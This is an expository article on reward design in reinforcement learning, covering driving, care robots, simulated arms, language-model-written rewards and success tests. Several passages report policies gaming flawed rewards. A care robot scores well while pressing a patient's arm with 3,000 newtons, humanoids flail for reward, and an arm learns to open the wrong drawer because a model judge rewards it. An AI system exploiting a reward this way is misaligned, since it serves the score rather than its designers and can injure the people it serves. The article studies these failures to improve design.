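They then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards for which they could work out both scores, seven gave the higher score to the car that crashed.

Suppose, for example, that a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points per kilometre and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes halfway has already earned 50 points, so a crash penalty of 40 leaves it with 10, which is still more than it would get for staying parked. With a penalty of 60, the crash scores −10, which is worse than parking. But driving still has a higher expected score than parking unless the car crashes more than about once every 6 kilometres. The designer would need a penalty of about ten million points to make parking better than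 driving for any car that crashes more than once in a million kilometres.

Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for the nine published rewards. Under all of them, driving could score higher than parking even if the car crashed more often than they estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American would. Under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored higher at about 2,000 times that crash rate. One of the rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, and the others were for research rather than public roads. The designers may also have kept penalties low because a car that faces a huge crash penalty early in training can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves.

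A designer has to choose a crash penalty for a dense reward, and also for a goal-only reward that penalizes failure. But Knox and colleagues count at least eight aspects of driving that matter, including fuel use, passenger comfort and obeying the law, and a designer who scores them all has to weigh each one against the rest.

Eight of the teams behind the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched how it drove, changed the reward's weights or terms, and trained it again until they were satisfied. This has some value, since Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the papers' rewards and suspect that the designers had noticed and fixed them. But a reward adjusted until one algorithm performs well may not suit another algorithm, or the same one with different settings.

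Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward for this task is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A designer can give 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise.

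Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean that the order stayed the same).

They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward for this task in an hour. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple version. Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones.

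One participant set the reward at −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers seem to rank the conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to drink forever. An agent that keeps drinking gets 0.3 at every step, while one that goes looking for food risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1 per step. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each condition was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

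Participants who tried several rewards didn't reliably submit their best one either. Of the 22 who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had previously tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues ran this comparison with their own settings, so the submitted rewards may have done better with the settings participants had chosen. That would still mean participants had fitted their rewards to a particular setup.

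It's hard to know how far these figures apply outside a small grid and a one-hour session. A professional would have more time, but also many more than four numbers to choose. In a survey by the same team, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

A reward can also stop working when the learner becomes more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that some agents trained on a flawed reward abruptly changed their behaviour past a certain level of capability, and their performance on the true objective fell sharply. Tests with a weaker agent would not have revealed the flaw.

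### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulator, without any reward code, and asked it to write a dense reward as a short program. Their system then improved the reward through a loop with four stages:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different rewards.
2. The system trains a policy in simulation with each reward that runs without errors.
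3. It scores each policy with a separate measure of success and keeps the best reward.
4. It gives GPT-4 that reward and a record of how each term changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

The loop runs for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task. This produced up to 400 rewards per task, far more than a person could write and test by hand.

The record of individual terms can show why a reward failed, while the success score shows only that it did. For example, a term that never changes during training probably isn't helping the robot learn. Without this record, the average score on a set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

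In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target angle. GPT-4 changed a constant in the rotation term, added a penalty for spinning the object too fast and replaced the plain distance d between fingers and object with e^(−10d). With d in metres, moving a fingertip one centimetre closer raises the new term by only 0.0007 from half a metre away, but by 0.06 from 5 centimetres away. Almost two-thirds of the reward for closeness comes from the last 10 centimetres. An experienced designer might make the same change, but would need to know why it could help.

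The machine-written rewards matched or beat the tasks' original rewards on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). The comparison was demanding in some ways, because the tasks' designers wrote the original rewards and Ma and colleagues used training settings chosen to suit those rewards. But Eureka could select from hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison.

When Ma and colleagues started Eureka's search from a human-written reward, the result was better than either the human's reward or the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but less good at turning them into a reward. This fits what Booth and colleagues saw, since their participants understood hunger and thirst but had trouble turning them into a reward.

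Individual machine-written rewards still fail often. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, includes a round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button. All eight rewards ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies trained with them ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka's loop works because it can discard most of the rewards the model writes, which requires training a policy with each one.

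The BIRD benchmark represents 14 published reward-design methods as variations on the same loop. It compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks under the same training conditions, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, was the strongest overall, though it fell behind another method on humanoid robots. The differences between the rest were mostly small.

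They also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped: keeping the policy version that scored highest on its own reward during training, summarising the feedback given to the model, selecting rewards by task success, and showing the model its last four attempts. Many choices that the researchers expected to help, including several of their own ideas, made little difference. Experts' intuitions about automating reward design seem not much more reliable than their intuitions about rewards.

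All this training is practical because it takes place in simulation. A typical search in the benchmark trains 40 policies for a million steps each. At the pace of the UR5 arm that Mahmood and colleagues used, those 40 million steps would take about 18 days of continuous movement, not counting resets.

### From writing rewards to checking them

These systems have largely removed the need for expertise in writing a dense reward, at least for simulated tasks with a known measure of success. But they still need that measure. For Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks, it was a yes-or-no success test, the same rule that a goal-only reward uses. So the goal-only rule is still needed, now to choose between dense rewards, and any mistake in it affects every choice.

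Some methods replace the success measure with a vision-language model that judges the robot's performance from images. The BIRD researchers built one such method, ERA-U, by adding a few simple design choices to an existing system. It ranked above every earlier method except REvolve, without access to the benchmark's score. This weakens the case that a person has to write a success test for every task, but the model can judge only what the images show, and a camera can't show how hard a robot is pressing on a patient's arm.

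A policy may also score well while behaving badly. The benchmark includes simulated humanoids that have to walk or crawl, scored by the hand-written rewards that came with those tasks. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. Some of the robots flailed. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored similarly to the learned policies.

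The failures here are, if anything, another example of how hard dense rewards are to get right. They aren't evidence that language models write worse rewards than people do, because people wrote these. They do show that when an automated search has a flawed target, a better search finds better ways to exploit the flaw.

Reading the code isn't enough to catch such problems. The BIRD researchers compared machine-written rewards with the rewards supplied with the tasks and found almost no relation between how similar they were and how well the trained policies performed, so a reward can look unfamiliar and still work well. Someone therefore has to look at the behaviour and at the evidence used to judge it. In the BIRD project, human inspectors found that some task descriptions were inaccurate and that the vision-language model had scored clips in which the camera view hid the part of the scene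 that mattered.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic check. It measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The person doesn't have to write a reward, but the check can mislead if their stated preferences don't reflect what they really think.

Checking behaviour takes less specialised knowledge than writing a reward. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in ordinary language what it should do differently, and GPT-4 revised the reward. Twenty people who hadn't seen the robot before then compared videos, and a large majority preferred the revised gait to the one Eureka had found by maximising its success score. The revised gait was a little slower but looked safer and more stable, qualities the original score didn't measure.

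## Why step-by-step rewards are unclear when people are involved

A designer who writes a dense reward for stacking bricks at least knows what progress looks like. When people are involved, this is often unclear too. The problem takes a different form in each of three cases:

- A robot acts on a person's body or works beside it, for example by feeding or washing a patient. A dense reward would have to score comfort.
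- A simulated human body has to move as people do, so that engineers can try out a keyboard or control panel on it. A dense reward would have to score how natural each movement is.
- A robot helps someone whose goal it doesn't know. A dense reward would have to score progress towards that unknown goal.

### Scoring a patient's comfort

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) defines dense rewards for five simulated care tasks, including feeding, tooth brushing and scratching an itch. In the scratching task, the robot earns a reward for bringing its tool close to an itch on the patient's arm. Within 10 centimetres of the itch, it can earn an extra reward, which is highest when the tool moves at 0.1 metres per second and presses with 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object. For tooth brushing, the target force is 1 newton.

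Nobody can be confident that these numbers are right, because a comfortable force depends on the patient, the spot and the itch. Hinckeldey and colleagues allow for this with a second reward for the patient's preferences, which scores force, speed and the number of separate touches. By default, any force from 1.5 to 3.5 newtons gets the full score, while 3.6 newtons gets about 55%, though a real patient's comfort is unlikely to drop so suddenly.

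They also varied these preferences to create hundreds of simulated patients for each task. When a robot trained with five of these patients and then worked with 625 others, its performance fell, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to new preferences. The test was deliberately hard because the five patients were those who cared most about speed, and the drop in performance was smaller when training included a wider mix. A robot might therefore cope with varied patients, but only if their preferences fall within the range the designer chose.

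Designers also have to decide which parts of comfort to reward. Assistive Gym, an older set of simulated care tasks, can score seven kinds of preference. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) gave three of them weights of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.05 in its version of the scratching task and switched off the other four.

### Judging comfort by eye

Designers usually correct a reward by watching the robot, but force is hard to see. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched clips of trained robots and rated how fully each one had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks. They also rated the care tasks higher than the benchmark did, with an average of 0.45 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool often seemed to be in the right place, but the camera was too far away to show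 whether it was touching the patient.

The raters also judged naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task in the way they expected. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). They were also less consistent about naturalness (0.71) than about completion (0.91) when they unknowingly rated the same clip twice.

This study was very small, with only 24 clips scored by both raters for completion and 17 for naturalness, so chance could explain some of the difference. Both raters were also co-authors of the paper. They agreed easily when the movement was bizarre, and 70 of 73 naturalness ratings for simulated humanoids were the lowest possible. But a dense reward has to score small improvements, and people may agree much less about those.

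### The 3,000-newton scratch

A goal-only reward wouldn't require a formula for comfort, but it would also miss excessive force used on the way to the goal. One policy that the BIRD researchers examined controlled a robot that scratched a simulated patient's itch. At one point, the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a thousand times the target force and about the weight of 300 kilograms.

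This policy was trained on a reward written by a language model, and the researchers then graded it with Assistax's own task and preference rewards. It earned at least 75% of the available task reward but did badly on the preference reward. Although the task reward wasn't the training reward, it may have influenced the policy indirectly, because several of the methods in the benchmark use it to choose between candidate rewards.

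The policy could score well because of how the task reward depends on force. For a force of f newtons, the extra reward for scratching is proportional to (f/3)e^(−f/3). This is 0.37 at 3 newtons, 0.0005 at 30 and practically 0 at 3,000, but it is never negative. Pressing with 3,000 newtons therefore earns the robot almost the same reward as pressing with 30, and in both cases it keeps the reward for being near the itch. If the press lasted only ten of the episode's 1,000 steps, the robot would lose at most 1% of the reward it could earn for scratching.

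Assistax models bodies as rigid shapes. Skin and muscle give way on a real arm, so the force might be lower, but the incentive would be the same.

Suppose the designer instead gives only a reward of 1 for touching the itch and moving the tool across it. A scratch at 3 newtons then earns the same reward as one at 3,000 newtons. A penalty for each step could make the robot more dangerous, because it favours arriving sooner, and a faster arm hits harder. The goal-only reward is easier to write here only because it leaves out the patient's comfort and safety.

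The designer can add a limit, so that an attempt succeeds only if the force never exceeds, say, 5 newtons. This requires choosing one number instead of writing a formula, and published standards can help. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, lists limits for sustained pressure and brief impacts. The BIRD researchers cite it to support their judgement that 3 kN would cause severe pain.

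The designer can also put the limit in the robot's controller instead of its reward, like the speed and acceleration limits that Mahmood and colleagues set for their robot arm. For a robot that works beside people without touching them, the controller can enforce a minimum distance. Such limits can prevent injury but still allow a harmless, unpleasant scratch.

### Making a simulated arm move like a person's

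A person can press a button with countless combinations of joint movements and muscle activity. Effort probably influences which combination people choose, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it, including energy use, jerkiness and changes in torque. But they haven't settled how people weigh effort against other aims, such as speed and accuracy.

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) compared rewards for simulated arms in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained more than 500 policies, each of which could take 12 to 72 hours. Their rewards combined up to three terms: a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. They tried three formulas for distance and four for effort, and varied the weights.

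They studied three tasks in detail, using an arm with 26 muscles. It had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen, hold a fingertip inside a target for half a second, or follow a moving target. They then checked their conclusions on typing and on steering a toy car with a joystick. These are the results without an effort term:

| Task | Bonus only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
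| Pressing the right button | Mostly learns just one button | Touches buttons from the side | Almost always succeeds |
| Pointing | Reaches only nearby targets | Hovers at the target's edge | Succeeds at least 90% of the time |
| Following a target | Follows accurately | Stays close but trembles | Stays close but sometimes slips out |
| Typing | Over 75% of characters wrong | Over 75% of characters wrong | At most 10% of characters wrong |
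| Steering the car | Never parks it | Parks it 40% of the time | Always parks it |

The bonus alone is a goal-only reward. It was enough only for following a target, where the arm earns the bonus at every step inside the target. The other four tasks needed both terms. Some of the bonus-only results come from a single training run, but the pattern is similar across those four tasks.

The arm completed the tasks without the effort term, though it sometimes pressed one of the buttons with the back of a finger. With too much weight on effort, all four formulas failed. One arm didn't move, one rose without bending, one bent but struggled to reach the button, and one reached only the lower buttons. Selder and colleagues recommend leaving effort out unless the arm trembles or moves erratically.

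These results are some evidence that such rewards aren't too hard to write. Without an effort term, the arm succeeded at pressing buttons every time with every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100, so the designer didn't need to choose the weight precisely. But an arm can complete a task without moving as a person would. Selder and colleagues judged whether movements were plausible partly by watching videos, which they acknowledge is subjective, and their rewards left out discomfort and pain. A goal-only reward wouldn't make the movements more natural either, because a button pressed with the back of a finger still counts as pressed.

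### Learning from people's reactions

People who can't write down what they want may still recognise it. In preference learning, they watch pairs of clips and choose the better one, and a network learns a reward that explains their choices. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward. For example, if the network gives clip A a total of 5 and clip B a total of 4, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

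People can also react without choosing anything. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to move a can past several obstacles, using brain signals that appear when someone notices a mistake. They point out that people usually prefer a robot to keep well clear of obstacles, even if this takes longer, and that this preference is hard to write into a reward.

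Their system estimates the probability, p, that the brain signal indicates an error, and adds a reward based on 1 − p to the success reward and collision penalty. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with this combined reward, 54% with a hand-written dense reward, and none with only the success reward and collision penalty.

However, the researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched another robot make mistakes, and nobody was watching this arm. The experiment suggests that a noisy signal can guide learning, since the system usually classified the recordings correctly only 70% to 90% of the time. It doesn't show that the signal would reflect what a person thinks of this robot's path.

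Comparing videos wouldn't have shown that the scratch used 3,000 newtons of force. A patient would feel that force, but to report it they would have to take part in the training, and taking part has its own limits.

### Checking a reward against a person's judgement

Designers can also check a reward against people's judgements before training a robot with it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* measures this agreement with the trajectory alignment coefficient. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs of behaviours that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

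In the paper's example, a reward gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% gets 4 on average, so it ranks above the parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car to the risky one but rank the other five pairs in the same order as the reward does. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

That looks like a fairly good score, but the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash. The coefficient weights every disagreement equally, so the designer also needs to look at which pairs are wrong. The coefficient also can't detect a fault that is missing from the examples, such as a violent press when the examples contain only gentle scratches.

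The measure seems to help designers. In one experiment, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the hunger-and-thirst task that Booth and colleagues used. They chose the better reward 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the ranking they had to match came from the task's own score, not from a real expert.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, where eleven practitioners each chose eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained with the rewards of the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, and even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a way to learn the reward automatically by maximising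 a smooth version of the coefficient.

Learned rewards vary widely in quality. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the coefficient to compare the rewards from five learning methods with the true rewards of simulated tasks. On a task that required a humanoid to stand, the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.63. One method scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on the standing task.

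The coefficient also needs a certain number of comparisons before it predicts later preferences reliably, as *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found in experiments with a racing game. The paper's main experiments had collected at most 40, which was probably too few.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Preferences and alignment scores are useful only if someone can say which behaviour is better. A robot helping someone may not know what that person is trying to do. If a kitchen robot sees someone walk towards the counter, it can't measure their progress or test whether they have succeeded without knowing their goal. A goal-only reward is therefore no easier to write than a step-by-step one.

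The robot could try to infer the goal from the person's behaviour. This is difficult, according to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), because people make mistakes, don't always know what they want and change their minds. The paper's alternative is to reward the helper for increasing the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions affect what happens next.

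Empowerment is the amount of information that the person's action gives about the later situation. Suppose a person at a crossroads is equally likely to take any of four paths. Knowing the choice narrows four possible outcomes to one, which is 2 bits of information. If boxes block two of the paths, two of the choices leave the person standing still, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is 0. A helper rewarded with this amount has a reason to clear the boxes, even without knowing where the person wants to go.

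This is a dense reward, but nobody has to write a new one for each task. The helper learns to predict later situations with and without information about the person's latest action. The reward comes from the difference between the two predictions.

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the paper's method outscored a helper that inferred the person's reward on all three kitchen layouts tested. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 39 for the inferring helper and 69 for one that acted at random. So acting on a bad guess about what someone wants can be worse than acting at random. But the people in these experiments were simulated, and the helper had access to all their actions, which may be hard to observe in a real kitchen.

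In support of the method, the paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that people's goals cover all possible situations evenly. Real goals are less evenly spread, and some involve giving up options. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. A helper designed only to keep options open might work against that decision.

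Helping one person can also restrict another, for example when a robot moves a box out of its user's way and into someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a helper, its user and a bystander in randomly generated grids of walls and boxes. Compared with a reference helper, such as one that acted at random, the trained helper reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. Even when the layouts stayed the same, the rate depended heavily on the helper's objective.

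*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that the standard measure doesn't combine the interests of several people, and that it ignores both whether people reach their goals and the limits on their reasoning. To include the bystander, a designer would have to decide how to weigh one person's freedom against another's, and neither person's behaviour reveals the right weighting.

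## Recognising success: the specification work that remains

Even when the goal is known, the designer of a goal-only reward has to supply a success test, which is a procedure for deciding whether the robot has reached the goal. The argument for goal-only rewards depends on finished tasks being easier to recognise than progress is to score. This is plausible, since a dense reward has to score every situation on the way to the goal, not just the final one. But an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" leaves much of the success test unspecified.

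### What counts as done

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how robots exploit flawed rewards, counts an attempt as successful once the middle drawer is out by 54 millimetres, even if the robot also opens the drawer above. The researchers had to choose both rules, because neither follows from the instruction.

The test must also specify how long the condition has to hold. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with a model that reasons about video, counts an attempt as successful if the condition holds at any single step, so a robot can pass a lifting task even if it immediately drops the object.

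Finally, some sensor has to detect the difference between success and failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that a robot's own check had wrongly marked as successful. Readings from the robot's joints could help identify these failures, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would miss.

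Designers have several ways to build a test:

| Test | Who can set it up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position threshold | Someone who can measure the object's position | A sensor for each object, except in simulation |
| Share of the camera image that the target fills | Someone who can choose a cut-off | A target that stands out and a suitable camera view |
| Goal image | Anyone who can finish the task by hand and photograph it | Deciding how close a match has to be |
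| Trained classifier | An operator to label examples and an engineer to train the network | Thousands of labelled images per task |
| Human judge | Anyone who understands the task | Someone's attention at every attempt |
| Vision-language model | Anyone who can describe the finished task, with an engineer to connect the model | Checking its answers, and a delay for each one |

Vasan and colleagues judged success in their camera-based tasks by the share of the image's pixels that the target filled. This measure works for reaching a target, because the target looks larger as the camera approaches, but it can't show whether a shirt is folded.

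Some of the best evidence for specifying tasks by their goals comes from classifiers trained to recognise success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a classifier as the only reward for each task, because they considered reward shaping slow to design and sometimes infeasible. With demonstrations and human corrections, physical robots learned tasks such as assembling parts of a computer in 1 to 2.5 hours, with near-perfect success on almost all of them.

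*PAKT* (2026) shows roughly how much work a classifier takes. An operator steers the robot through short attempts and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. This produces about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure for each task. If the camera records ten images a second, that is less than eight minutes of footage. But the operator has to know which failures to stage. For inserting a memory module, these failures include a module that is only partly in and one that touches the wrong slot.

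A human judge needs no training images, and the RECAP method also relies on people to label attempts. But people need rules if their judgements are to agree. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores robot videos from 1 to 5 with a written checklist. A 5 means the final state meets every requirement, and a 4 means it misses one minor requirement. The detailed instructions have to explain which requirements are minor, and that "left" means left as seen from the robot's base.

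### When most rewards are mistakes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the test for success passes 95% of successes and 2% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, on average, the test rewards 9.5 of the 10 successes and 19.8 of the 990 failures. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 rewards, or 32%, are for real successes.

Later in training, once the robot succeeds half the time, 98% of the rewards from the same test are correct. For 90% of rewards to be correct at the start, the test could pass only about 0.1% of failures. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, the designer would have to try it on about 3,000 failures without it passing any.

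Running the test at every step makes this harder. If it wrongly passes one image in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will pass about 21% of failed attempts that last 240 steps. The real figure would probably be lower, because mistakes on neighbouring images tend to occur together. Even so, a test that looks accurate on single images can be poor at judging whole attempts.

Random mistakes do less damage than these figures suggest. If every success has a 95% chance of passing and every failure a 2% chance, a policy with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.95p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.93p. This rises with p, so the most successful policy still earns the most, though it takes longer to find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of similar errors in training language models, found that random errors mostly delay learning, while systematic false positives can derail it if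 the model can trigger them.

The 2% could instead come from a single kind of failure, such as a peg resting on the rim of its hole, which makes up 2% of early failures and always passes the test. The robot will then at first leave the peg on the rim about twice as often as it inserts it, and each reward for doing so makes that behaviour more likely. More practice won't correct this, because leaving the peg on the rim always earns 1 and inserting it earns 0.95 on average, so the best policy under this test is never to insert the peg.

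*CriticHack* reports this kind of drift in a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer, with rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that judges robot videos. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

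Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training at first makes outcomes that score above the average more frequent, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common, and attempts that achieved little became rarer. A yes-or-no version of the score wouldn't have helped, because at the cut-off that Robometer's developers recommend, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed and only 73% of successes did.

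An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because the robot had done very little. For wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The effect carried over to a physical arm, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before the simulated training to 24.2% after it.

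Designers can look for such errors before training. The *CriticHack* method is to run the initial policy a few hundred times, label the wrong-object failures, and check whether they score higher than the attempts they could replace. Its predictions were right in all nine of the paper's studies. However, the designer has to anticipate the failure, and the initial policy has to produce it often enough to measure.

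Another option is to correct the test during training. *SERL* (2024) describes a method that labels every state the robot visits as a failure and retrains the classifier after each round. A state that fooled the classifier soon loses its high score. Real successes are also labelled as failures, but they appear among the examples of success too, which keeps their scores from falling as far. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the user instead labels some of the states the robot reaches. This avoids the wrong labels, but someone has to be available during training.

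### Replacing the key press

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, tested whether a vision-language model could replace the person who presses a key after each success. A physical arm had to close a red drawer, put an apple on a plate and stack two cubes. It trained for 30,000 steps on each task, with one camera and three example videos. Their system, VLMeg, judges each attempt in four stages:

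1. A video generator, adapted to the example videos, produces a clip of a successful attempt from the current starting position.
2. A small network compares each camera image with the later frames of this clip. If no image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt earns no success reward.
3. Otherwise, the system selects the most similar image and sends it to GPT-5.5, along with the starting image and the clip's final frame.
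4. GPT-5.5 answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't.

The selection matters because the model's judgement is fragile. On 20 images of a simulated tap, it was right every time with reference images and 42% of the time without them. On another 20, in which the arm's pose differed from the example's, it recognised two of the ten successes and wrongly passed two of the ten failures. It was as likely to pass a failure as a success, so its answers were uninformative. Both samples are tiny, but the difference between their results is large.

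Someone also has to describe success precisely. The prompt for a simulated button includes a warning that the post under the button may get shorter before the button is fully pressed, and that this doesn't count as success. The prompt for the physical cubes defines success as the white cube on top of the yellow one, but the paper's task description has the yellow one on top. This may only be a slip in the write-up, but a similar mistake in a real success test would reward the wrong stack.

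With VLMeg, the arm's success rate rose steadily on the three physical tasks and people had to intervene less and less. With RoboReward, Lee and colleagues' model, interventions stayed frequent and success didn't improve reliably. Liu and colleagues say that RoboReward struggled to distinguish near-successes from actual successes.

This is good evidence that a model can replace the key press, but not that a success test is enough by itself. VLMeg also gave a dense bonus for following the generated clip, and people still corrected the robot. In simulation, an arm trained with only the bonus could earn a high reward by copying the right movement without moving the object, while the success test alone gave rewards too rarely for efficient learning.

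RoboReward had done better in its developers' own experiments, which started from a policy that already had some skill. Lee and colleagues trained a physical arm on two tasks with three different judges and tested each result 20 times:

| Judge | Toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

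Gemini gave full marks to a monkey that was still hovering above the towel and to a drawer that hadn't moved. It also gave 2 out of 5 to a drawer the robot had opened.

RoboReward made similar mistakes in a more cluttered scene. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used it to train an arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack. RoboReward passed 51 attempts, but only 6 of them (12%) had succeeded, a much lower share than the third in the example above. When the task was to put corn in a pot, RoboReward often gave full marks to attempts that left the corn near the pot, and the trained robot often dropped the corn elsewhere in the dish rack.

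Robometer marked 18 attempts at the bowl task as successful, and all 18 were. But in the *CriticHack* experiments, it marked most of the wrong-drawer failures as successful too. Designers therefore can't assume that a success test that works on one task will work on another.

### Is progress really harder to judge?

Lee and colleagues also report evidence against the premise. In three simulated tasks, they trained one model to predict success from video and others to predict progress. Robots learned significantly better from the predicted progress. They also learned well from the simulator's true success signal, so the problem seems to have been the success model's errors, not the yes-or-no form of the reward. Errors in progress scores may do less harm, because a model that slightly overrates a near miss gives it a 5 instead of a 4, while a success model gives it a 1 instead of a 0.

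A bad progress score can do harm even when a person judges success. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) combined human success labels with progress scores from Robometer. In a cup-stacking task, Robometer gave about half the full score before any cup had moved, because some cups were already stacked. The robot's success rate fell from 45% before training to 5% after it. In a pouring task, Robometer gave a failed attempt 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way, while a person gave it 0.4.

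Retraining Robometer with a few examples of failure for each task raised average success over three tasks from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on the version. Easily collected examples, such as videos of people failing at the task by hand, worked nearly as well as failures recorded on the robot.

### Learning the probability of success

If the final judgements of success or failure are reliable, a model can learn a dense reward from them without anyone defining progress. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model, eVTA₀, to predict from recent camera images how likely an attempt is to succeed.

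Suppose a robot grasps a carrot half the time and, when it does, places it correctly 80% of the time. The probability of success is 0.4 before the grasp, 0.8 after a good grasp and 0 after a miss. The average after the attempt is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4, the same as before it. Wu and colleagues prove that the current probability always equals the average of the next step's probabilities, so the model can learn each step's probability from the next step's, working backwards from the outcome, as a value function does.

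The reward at each step is the predicted probability minus 1. Without this subtraction, the robot could get more total reward by prolonging an attempt. The probability is the value function for an undiscounted reward of 1 at success, but here it serves as the reward.

In simulation, eVTA₀ learned from 1,600 attempts, 710 of which failed. After robots trained with its rewards for 6,400 episodes, their success rates rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four sets of tasks. On the set with the longest tasks, the rise was 10.8 points, while training on the plain success signal lowered the success rate by 1.4 points.

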